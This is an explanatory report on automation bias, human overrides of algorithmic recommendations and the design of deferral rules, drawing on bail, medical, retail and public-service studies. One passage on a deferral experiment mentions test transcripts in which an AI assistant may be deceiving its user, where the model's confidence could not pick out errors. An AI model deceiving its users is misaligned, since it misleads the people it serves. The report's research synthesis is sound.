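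Organisations should care whether people over-trust machines in particular or any confident adviser. If the problem is specific to machines, telling people about the machine's error rate might help. Otherwise, staff would also over-trust a senior colleague's notes in the file.

### Protection from blame

Following an AI recommendation may be safer for a reviewer than overriding it, even when she suspects it is wrong. If she follows it and is wrong, she can point to the recommendation, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she bears the blame alone.

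In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky's bail rules that comes close to isolating this incentive. Within about a day of an arrest there, a judge hears the case by telephone and decides in a few minutes whether the person must post money to leave jail. A checklist tool scored each defendant from 0 to 24 for the risk of rearrest or failing to appear in court, and officials told judges whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, and judges could still demand money by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

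Albright examined about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Among defendants at low or moderate risk, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, while decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, so the recommendation appears to have influenced them beyond the information it carried.

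She also compared defendants whose scores fell just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points. This increase of 6.2 points is large compared with the 16 per cent of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail.

The law had also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which Albright estimated judges had previously used in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, she put the effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent in lenient decisions for these borderline defendants. As a further check, she looked at people arrested for minor offences with no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low risk. Their chance of avoiding money bail also rose by about 15 points.

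Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. The data fit that account, but she did not measure blame or fear of it. The recommendation also came from the state legislature, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature's wishes. The study shows that judges deferred to the recommendation, but it does not establish that the additional lenient decisions were wrong. Even after lenient decisions rose, judges still required money bail from roughly half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it.

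Elections provide another test of the blame explanation, because blame can do more harm to a judge who is about to face voters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in how many released defendants reoffended or failed to appear. But judges who wanted to look tough would have detained more people before an election even without an algorithm, so this supports the blame explanation only weakly.

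Responsibility can also make people check more. *Accountability and Automation Bias* found that students made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The effect of accountability may therefore depend more on what an organisation blames people for than on how much it blames them. For example, an officer who must explain every decision to override the AI, but never a decision to accept its output, has a reason to accept it.

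### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

*Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies and described the bias as "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields", as quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. Some of the clinical studies counted how often people abandoned a correct answer for wrong computer advice, and found that they did so in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. The 38 changes in the pathology study fall within that range, at 7 per cent.

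These percentages are shares of all decisions, not of the AI's errors, so they are easy to misread. Suppose clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 7 per cent of all cases. If the AI is wrong in half of all cases, they give up a correct answer for 14 per cent of its errors. If it is wrong in a tenth, they do so for 70 per cent. The percentages also exclude cases where the clinician was already wrong and the AI confirmed the mistake.

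Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate from clinical research that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong judgment by 26 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a clinician who would err in 20 per cent of cases without advice would err in about 25 per cent with wrong advice.

*Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians accepted a false automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in about a quarter of cases. A tenth of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

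Radiologists did far worse in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

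| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives each group's correction rate. Readers also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions (middle column), so they were not simply copying. Because 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, a reader who followed every one would have scored 70 per cent. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would have scored about 62 per cent and the very experienced about 71.

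Diagnostic Imaging reports that nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without AI, an important limitation that the researchers acknowledged. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult, and radiologists might have miscategorized them even without a suggestion. The experiment shows that radiologists were far less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but not how many of their errors the suggestions caused.

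Sánchez adds that no patient depended on the readings and that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40. The high error rate exaggerates how many wrong readings a clinic would see. It may not exaggerate the share of errors that readers accept, because readers might be more suspicious of a system that is often wrong than of one that is almost always right.

Chatbots raise the same problem with free text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the chatbot's recommendations unaltered. For the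 other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group was which then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given and the next steps proposed.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the researchers report an effect of 14.0 points, which comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores. The raw gap falls within the preprint's 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted effect, which runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points.

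Both figures probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects a physician who reads it. Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the chatbot. The trial therefore measured the effect of making flawed advice available, which a hospital would want to know before buying such a tool. The age of the model matters less here than in tests of accuracy, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

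### Whether automation bias is general

The best-known evidence against a general automation bias comes from *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm in any of the experiments, including the last, in which the participants were civil servants.

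In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, their results may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for the same officials years later.

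Judges also differ widely in how far they follow risk tools, and follow them inconsistently for different types of defendant, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathology experts they studied were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether the AI was right or wrong. *Beyond AI advice* reports a similar reluctance to switch when the AI was right.

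Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers mean by automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people prefer a machine's advice to a human's and found that they don't, while Qazi and colleagues found that wrong advice makes people's work worse. Both findings can be true. In the 2021 experiment with physicians, wrong advice harmed their diagnoses, and it made little difference who seemed to have given it. Anyone deciding how much checking a system needs should care mostly about the harm. An applicant who loses her housing support because an officer accepted a wrong recommendation is no better off if the officer would have accepted it from a colleague too.

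Wrong advice has caused harm among pilots, radiologists, physicians and students, but the size of the effect has varied too much to assume a rate. Correction rates ranged from about 75 per cent down to 20 across the automated heart readings and the mammogram experiment alone. People seem to resist most when they already have an answer of their own, and least when checking is hard or when the system has stayed silent and given them nothing to disagree with. An officer who accepts only the recommendations that match her prejudices is a separate danger, because her override rate could look ordinary.

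### What expertise and training change

Experience reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of those cases wrong. In the pathology study, people with more years of experience relied on the AI less, and people who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less. Reliance was higher when people felt confident while using the AI. It is unclear from the study whether that confidence led them to rely on the AI or agreeing with the AI made them feel confident.

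Less experienced people also gain the most from correct advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong support made people less accurate than they were alone. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. If an office gives its AI to new officers because they benefit most, its users will be the people least able to catch the AI's errors.

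In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians were still prone to automation bias after a 20-hour course. As Sánchez points out, the course may still have helped. Every participant had taken it, so the trial could not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared kinds of training and instructions for people working alone and in crews of two. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a warning can remind people to check the aid's instructions against the gauges, but when the aid gives no instruction, nothing prompts them to check. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that the bias affects novices and experts alike and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That is fair if it means that no training has eliminated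 the bias, but too strong if it means that training never reduces it.

In that experiment, crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions. A benefits office that asks two officers to sign each refusal could likewise see no fewer of these errors, particularly if both officers read the system's recommendation first.

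## When human overrides make results worse

When a system is usually right, a benefits officer who overrides even a small share of its correct outputs can introduce as many errors as they fix. Wrong overrides and over-reliance mostly have different causes, so a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

### Why people overrule a better system

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That finding explains a general reluctance better than it explains why people who use a system every day overrule it in some cases and not others.

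Overconfidence is a more likely cause in those cases. The officer notices something about an applicant that the system did not use, and she is too sure that it matters. Feedback might correct this, but a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

Others override because they see it as their job to contribute something. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in the United States, many of them officers who prepare risk reports on defendants for the court. Officers departed from a tool's result when it conflicted with their sense of duty or morality. Earlier studies she reviews found that some frontline workers distrusted the output, feared losing their skills or had no guidance on what to do when they disagreed with it.

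Some of these overrides are missing from counts of formal overrides. Officers in Virginia must justify a formal override in writing, but they can also change a score by the way they fill in the form. The state's tool asks whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he did not care whether the person paid tax on the income, as long as they had the job. He may have been right.

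People also overrule a system because they are pursuing a different goal. At the fashion retailer Zara, an algorithm recommended clearance prices to maximise revenue over the whole sale. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* describes Saez de Tejada Cuenca and Caro's study of seven of these sales. In a pilot, managers who followed the recommendations increased clearance revenue by almost 6 per cent. After Zara introduced the system worldwide, managers sometimes rejected more than half of the recommendations. They cut prices when the recommendation was to leave them unchanged, or cut them by more than recommended. They were trying to clear stock because their weekly reports showed how much was left.

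Managers who more often departed from the advice earned less revenue. This comparison was observational, and managers with hard-to-sell stock may have had more reason to depart from the advice. But when Zara later gave managers revenue feedback that was easier to interpret, those who had overridden the system most began to follow it more, which supports the explanation about goals.

Most Zara managers were also more likely to override when they had too many recommendations to check. This seems to conflict with the evidence that busy people accept whatever recommendation they are given. Perhaps overloaded people do whatever takes the least thought. For a clinician, that may be accepting the answer on the screen, while Zara's managers already had a pricing habit they could follow.

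In public services, the competing goal may be political. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which 5,798 people made 20 decisions each. In a task modelled on real welfare decisions, participants reviewed an algorithm's decisions about financial support for local people and immigrants, and had the final say. They did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and sometimes added to them. Their political preferences affected which kinds of error they made.

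Paying participants for accuracy reduced their errors, which suggests that some errors came from lack of effort. Clearer instructions also reduced errors, which suggests that some came from people applying their own idea of who deserved support. Even with these measures, participants made more errors than the algorithm. Participants in an experiment have less training than benefits officers and nobody to answer to, so the error rates may not carry over to a real office. The influence of politics is more likely to carry over, since officers have political views too.

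### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations in a large American city, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge received a report that scored the defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The algorithm recommended jail for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16 per cent of defendants, and release for everyone else.

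The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless and whether a court officer had raised concerns. Judges usually decided from the report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release a low-risk defendant and 54 per cent of those to jail a high-risk one, or 18 per cent overall.

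The high-risk defendants judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested or miss court than the low-risk defendants they released in line with it. This does not show the overrides were mistakes, because the judges may still have picked the safest of the high-risk group. The comparison also leaves out everyone the judges jailed.

A fair comparison has to separate a judge's skill from her leniency. A lenient judge releases more defendants, so more of them will commit misconduct, even if she assesses risk as well as a strict judge does. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

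To do so, they needed to know how the people judges had jailed would have behaved if released. The court's rota in effect assigned judges to cases at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their results nearly show how that whole group behaves on release. For each score, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. Without this random assignment, they could have said only that somewhere between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

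An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with six for the 90 per cent figure.

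The law in this city allowed judges no aim other than preventing misconduct, though some may have had others. The results barely changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. The less accurate judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, but they tended to be the more accurate ones. The method would work less well where the law gives the decision-maker several aims, as it does in sentencing, because a decision that looks poor by one aim may be sensible by another.

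The algorithm was also a simple points system. A machine-learning model trained on the same information would have reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average, and 95 per cent of judges did worse than that model.

### What set the better judges apart

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10 per cent reliably, so to study what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm from all the others. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the stronger group lowered it by 1.5. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, which suggests that the difference was not just luck.

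The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. A court therefore could not identify its weaker judges by counting overrides. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not distinguish the two groups either. The only characteristic that did was a past career in the police, which made a judge about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group.

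The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers modeled each group's habits by using the algorithm's inputs to predict whom the judges would release. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their habits, so whatever made them depart from those habits was helping, while the weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs.

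The weaker judges were harsher on people without a telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were more lenient than the stronger judges towards defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, which predicted misconduct. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

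Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over their next four shifts, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

Some of the stronger judges' advantage may have come from helping defendants rather than from predicting their behavior. These judges were 9 points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have better results even if she assesses risk no better than the algorithm. The study cannot fully separate the two explanations. A court could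 test whether the conditions explain the advantage by having the algorithm recommend them too.

### Old and new products at a car-parts retailer

An organisation can measure the effect of overrides more directly by carrying out some of them and ignoring others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, did this at a company that sells replacement car parts. An algorithm flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, and the company's buyers could choose to keep them. The buyers rejected more than half of the algorithm's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* Over 12 months and across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others that the researchers picked at random.

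The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent, but the effect depended on how long a product had been on the market. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for products in the growth stage, which were new and still gaining sales. They lowered it for mature and declining products, which include most car parts.

A new product has little sales history for an algorithm to learn from. But the buyers talk to suppliers, who also sell parts to the car dealerships that do warranty repairs. A supplier can therefore see demand for a new part before independent shops do. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers exchange such information all the time.

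The experiment does not establish that those conversations produced the gain. Every override kept a product that the algorithm would have removed. If the algorithm was too quick to remove new products, a rule against removing any of them might have done as well as the buyers. The retailer could test this by comparing the buyers' choices with that rule. But the loss on older products is hard to attribute to anything but the overrides, because the stores that carried them out were chosen at random.

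### Leaving a tool unused

Zara's managers and the car-parts buyers rejected advice they had received. Other people never obtain the advice, and the overall results can look similar. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds, and its algorithms report signs of heart failure, an irregular rhythm or valve disease.

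After a year, practices with the device had not detected more heart failure than the others. The ratio of their detection rates was 0.94 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). But the practices recorded only 12,725 examinations with the device among some 702,000 registered patients. Low use could therefore explain the result, which does not by itself show that the AI was poor or that doctors overruled it. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports that use fell in some practices because the device added steps to the consultation and did not work well with their electronic records.

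Patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure as patients who were not. This is weak evidence that the device works, because doctors probably used it on patients who already seemed unwell. The randomised comparison shows what happens when a health service supplies the device to practices, rather than when a doctor uses it.

Parasuraman and Riley's term "disuse" covers both leaving an AI stethoscope in a drawer and reading a recommendation but rejecting it. The two problems need different remedies. Doctors who don't use the stethoscope because it slows them down need a quicker one, not lessons in when to trust AI. An office should therefore record whether staff opened a recommendation as well as whether they followed it. Otherwise it may mistake an officer who never saw the advice for one who disagreed with it.

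### Where human judgment did better

Removing human discretion made results worse at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Managers there used to decide which legal analyst would handle each case against a company. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested an algorithm that took over this job, using 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The study randomly assigned analysts to receive cases either from a manager or from the algorithm, which chose them based on deadlines, expected working time and each analyst's capacity.

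Analysts finished 44 per cent of the cases on time when managers assigned them and 38 per cent when the algorithm did. The gap was 5 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences among the cases and among the analysts. The evidence for this gap is moderate. A test suited to the small number of analysts gave a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100.

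How the managers used their discretion makes the result more believable. They gave more of the complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm hardly did, and the loss occurred mainly in complex cases. Managers knew from daily contact who wrote well and who stayed reliable under pressure, but the agency's data didn't include this information. Many analysts were temporary staff, which probably made such knowledge more valuable than usual.

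This experiment did not test overrides, because managers could not change the algorithm's lists. Managers also had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to, so they may have chosen more carefully than they normally would. The results support keeping people in a decision when they know things the system does not, but don't show that managers would have improved the algorithm's lists by editing them. The agency also displayed suggested completion dates on some randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. The gain appeared mainly in cases that managers had assigned.

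Direct evidence of useful overrides comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a tool the county gave these workers, which condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a single risk score. For a time, the tool miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services, so some scores were wrong.

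The workers could still see the correct records and, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), took them into account. They also sent some low-scoring cases for investigation because of what they had heard on the call or knew from experience. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the fault to study "corrective overrides", in which people depart from a score because it is wrong. They found that decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it, so the workers were not simply ignoring it. Riley cites other child-welfare research in which caseworkers' overrides reduced racial disparities.

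The hotline shows that people can catch errors when they have an independent source to check. It does not show how well they would do with only the score, or whether they overturn many correct scores when the tool works properly.

### Two trials of pretrial risk scores

Bail decisions have also produced evidence in favour of judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose which bail decisions judges would make with the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that many American courts use. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In each case, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit.

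Chance determined which defendants had a score, so the two groups contained a similar mix of people. If judges with the score release ten more people per thousand who then stay out of trouble, they must also have needlessly required bail from ten fewer. The researchers could therefore measure whether the score changed the judges' error rate without knowing how each person required to post bail would have behaved without that requirement.

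The score did not significantly change it. For missed court dates and violent crime, following the score alone would have produced more errors than the judges made, mostly by requiring bail from people who would not have offended. The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also suggested that the score's recommendations might be too severe.

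This does not necessarily contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so only the choice of whom to release mattered. The Dane County comparison also reflected how strict the judges and the score were. The score recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants, yet only 5 per cent of defendants had a new arrest for violence. If needless bail counts as heavily as a wrongful release, almost any more lenient decision-maker will do better than such a score. The judges may have done better mainly by being lenient. If so, the county could get much of the same benefit by making the score's recommendations more lenient.

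A newer trial in Utah found judges on the other side of the score. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests there. Utah judges made the initial decision from paper files, with no hearing. The shares of all cases in which judge and score disagreed were:

| Trial | Did the judge see the score? | Judge stricter than score | Judge more lenient than score |
|---|---|---|---|
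| Dane County | No | 9.4% | 20.7% |
| Dane County | Yes | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Utah | No | 52.7% | 5.0% |
| Utah | Yes | 46.1% | 5.6% |

In both places, judges agreed with the score a little more often when they saw it, but still often disagreed with it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, similarly concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

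Utah's judges made more lenient decisions with the score than without it. Whether those decisions were better depends on how much harm cash bail does compared with the offences it may prevent. The more harm someone attributes to bail, the better the decisions made with the score look. For some other weightings, the data were inconclusive. A county therefore needs to decide how many needless bail orders it would accept to prevent one offence before it can tell whether its judges override too much.

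Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Some people would offend either way, and for others bail might make things worse. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant without bail because she thinks it would achieve nothing has overridden the recommendation without disputing the prediction. She may be right, but she would need evidence about what bail does, which is harder to get than evidence about risk.

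### The information that justifies an override

The strongest reason to override is knowing that the system has used a wrong fact. The hotline workers only had to see that a family's record differed from what the tool had counted, which did not require them to predict better than the tool. Similarly, a benefits officer who finds that the system has treated a yearly salary as a monthly one can be confident in overriding it, even if she is usually worse than the system at deciding claims.

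Information the system lacks can also justify an override, but only if it helps to predict the outcome. The Peruvian managers' knowledge of their analysts probably helped, and the car-parts buyers' news from suppliers may have too. The system also lacked the information that a telephone number was missing, but judges made worse decisions when they relied on it. People are especially likely to overrate vivid or recent details, as the weaker judges did after hearing about someone else's violent crime.

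The stronger and weaker judges read the same kind of report, but the weaker ones gave its details the wrong weight. An officer who can name a fact that the system lacked may therefore still be wrong to override it. The office should check whether overrides made for that reason have usually turned out well. If they have, it may be able to add the fact to the system's inputs.

Facts that the system already uses are the weakest reason to override it. If its assessment already accounts for the debts in an applicant's bank statements, an officer who grants the claim because those debts look alarming is counting them twice. The officer has a much better reason if the applicant phones to say that she lost her job yesterday, because the system could not have included this information and the rules make income relevant. If the officer refuses a claim because the applicant sounded evasive on the same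 call, that decision also uses information the system lacks, but the officer would need evidence that her judgments of evasiveness are accurate.

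## Deciding which cases go to the machine and which to a person

The car-parts buyers' overrides improved decisions about new products but worsened decisions about old ones. If the retailer had let them override the algorithm only on new products, it could have kept the gain and avoided most of the loss. A benefits office can divide its work the same way, once it knows which kinds of case its officers decide better than the system does.

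### Five arrangements

For each class of decision, the office can let the AI decide alone, decide while an officer audits a sample, or decide the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to an officer. The office can also have an officer decide every case, with or without advice from the AI.

Letting the AI decide alone works well for decisions that are numerous, do little harm when wrong and are easy to reverse. If the system records a tenant's new address with the wrong flat number, a phone call can correct it, and checking every update would cost more than the mistakes do. The AI may also have to decide alone when a person has no time to review the case, as when a bank has only moments to block a suspicious card payment. The law forbids leaving some decisions to the AI alone, however accurate it is.

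Auditing a sample keeps most of the savings and shows whether the error rate is still low. It suits the yearly renewal of unchanged claims, because there are many of them and the office can reopen a wrong one and pay the arrears. It works poorly where harm comes quickly, since the auditor may find the mistake after the tenant has lost the flat. In a variant, staff have some time to object before a decision takes effect, which protects people only if staff check the pending decisions. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, puts this veto arrangement in the middle of a five-level scale of automation and gives spam filters as an example.

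Deferral, which means passing uncertain cases to a person, suits high-volume work where the AI is reliable on most cases and makes most of its mistakes on the rest.

Having the AI advise and a person decide every case makes sense where the person is more accurate than the AI or regularly has information it lacks, and where a mistake is serious enough to justify the time, as with refusing emergency accommodation. An AI agent that needs approval before each payment works similarly. Where the AI is more accurate, the experiments suggest that people will fail to use some of its good advice.

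Decisions without AI suit questions on which people's values differ, such as what counts as exceptional hardship, because the AI's recommendation could end up setting the policy. The office also needs officers to decide some ordinary cases unaided, because otherwise it cannot know how accurate they are on their own.

### How deferral works

Deferral starts with a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the AI's answer is to be right. Many systems calculate one along with the answer. Developers can also ask a language model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried both with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, taking 20 answers to each question. They chose the stated confidence because, after correction, it best predicted whether an answer was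 right.

The correction is called calibration. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the answers with a score of 90 per cent are right. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated, so developers use past cases with known answers to replace each raw score with roughly the share of answers at that level that were right. Xu and colleagues worked out the correction from 40 per cent of their questions and measured its effect on the other 60 per cent.

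A calibrated score can still be useless for deferral. Suppose the AI is right on 914 of 1,000 applications and gives every one a score of 91.4 per cent. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the office choose which files an officer should read. For that, right answers must also tend to score higher than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

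Next, the office sets a threshold. The AI decides the cases that score above it, and officers decide the rest. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applications fall above the threshold and the AI is right on 98 per cent of them, while it is right on only 65 per cent of the other 200. The result depends on how well the officers do on those 200:

| Who decides the 200 uncertain cases | Right among the 800 | Right among the 200 | Total right |
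|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 784 | 130 | 914 |
| Officers who are right 75% of the time | 784 | 150 | 934 |
| Officers who are right 60% of the time | 784 | 120 | 904 |

Sending low-confidence cases to officers raises accuracy only if the officers get more than 65 per cent of them right. Their accuracy on ordinary files is a poor guide, because an application with missing documents and irregular income may be hard for the officer as well as the AI. The office should have officers decide a sample of low-confidence cases without seeing the AI's answer, then establish which decisions were right.

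Even the better officers add only 20 correct decisions for every 200 files they review. At twenty minutes a file, each extra correct decision takes over three hours of staff time. If the AI is right on 80 per cent of the cases just below the threshold and officers are right on 75 per cent, lowering the threshold would save time and improve accuracy.

Refusals and grants also need different thresholds if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, a recommendation to refuse with a score of 90 per cent has the same expected harm as a recommendation to grant with a score of 70 per cent.

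### A test of deferral across tasks

Xu and colleagues tested deferral on 1,586 questions from eight sources, covering expert science, fact-finding, reading comprehension of long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They recruited 420 people online and took the majority answer to each question. On the questions held back for testing, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the human majority 49.9 per cent. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3 per cent, a gain over the model alone that was far too small to distinguish from chance.

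Choosing between the AI's answer and a person's could have gained little, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. Even a perfect rule for choosing would have reached about 78 per cent accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. It separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on one mixed set of 191 questions, with an AUROC of 0.81, but on the deception transcripts the AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

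The participants were not experts, and specialists would probably have corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the science questions. But GPT-5-mini was a small model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes to correct. An office with trained officers and a specialised system could see a larger or smaller gain, so it needs to measure its own.

### Learning which cases to defer

A fixed threshold does not account for who would receive the case. Two applications may both score 70 per cent, one because the handwriting is hard to read and the other because the business accounts are complicated. An officer may nearly always get the first right but do no better than the AI on the second.

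A learned deferral rule takes the person's likely accuracy into account. Developers collect past cases for which they have the AI's answer, a person's independent answer and the correct answer. They label each case by whether the AI or the person was more accurate, then train a second model to predict that label from the case file. If the second model predicts that the person will do better on a new case, the case goes to the person.

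The training data for the rule that assigns cases must include unaided human answers on cases where the AI was confident. If officers have only ever seen the doubtful files, the developers cannot tell how well those officers would do on the others. The rule is also fitted to one version of the AI and one group of staff, so it goes out of date when either changes.
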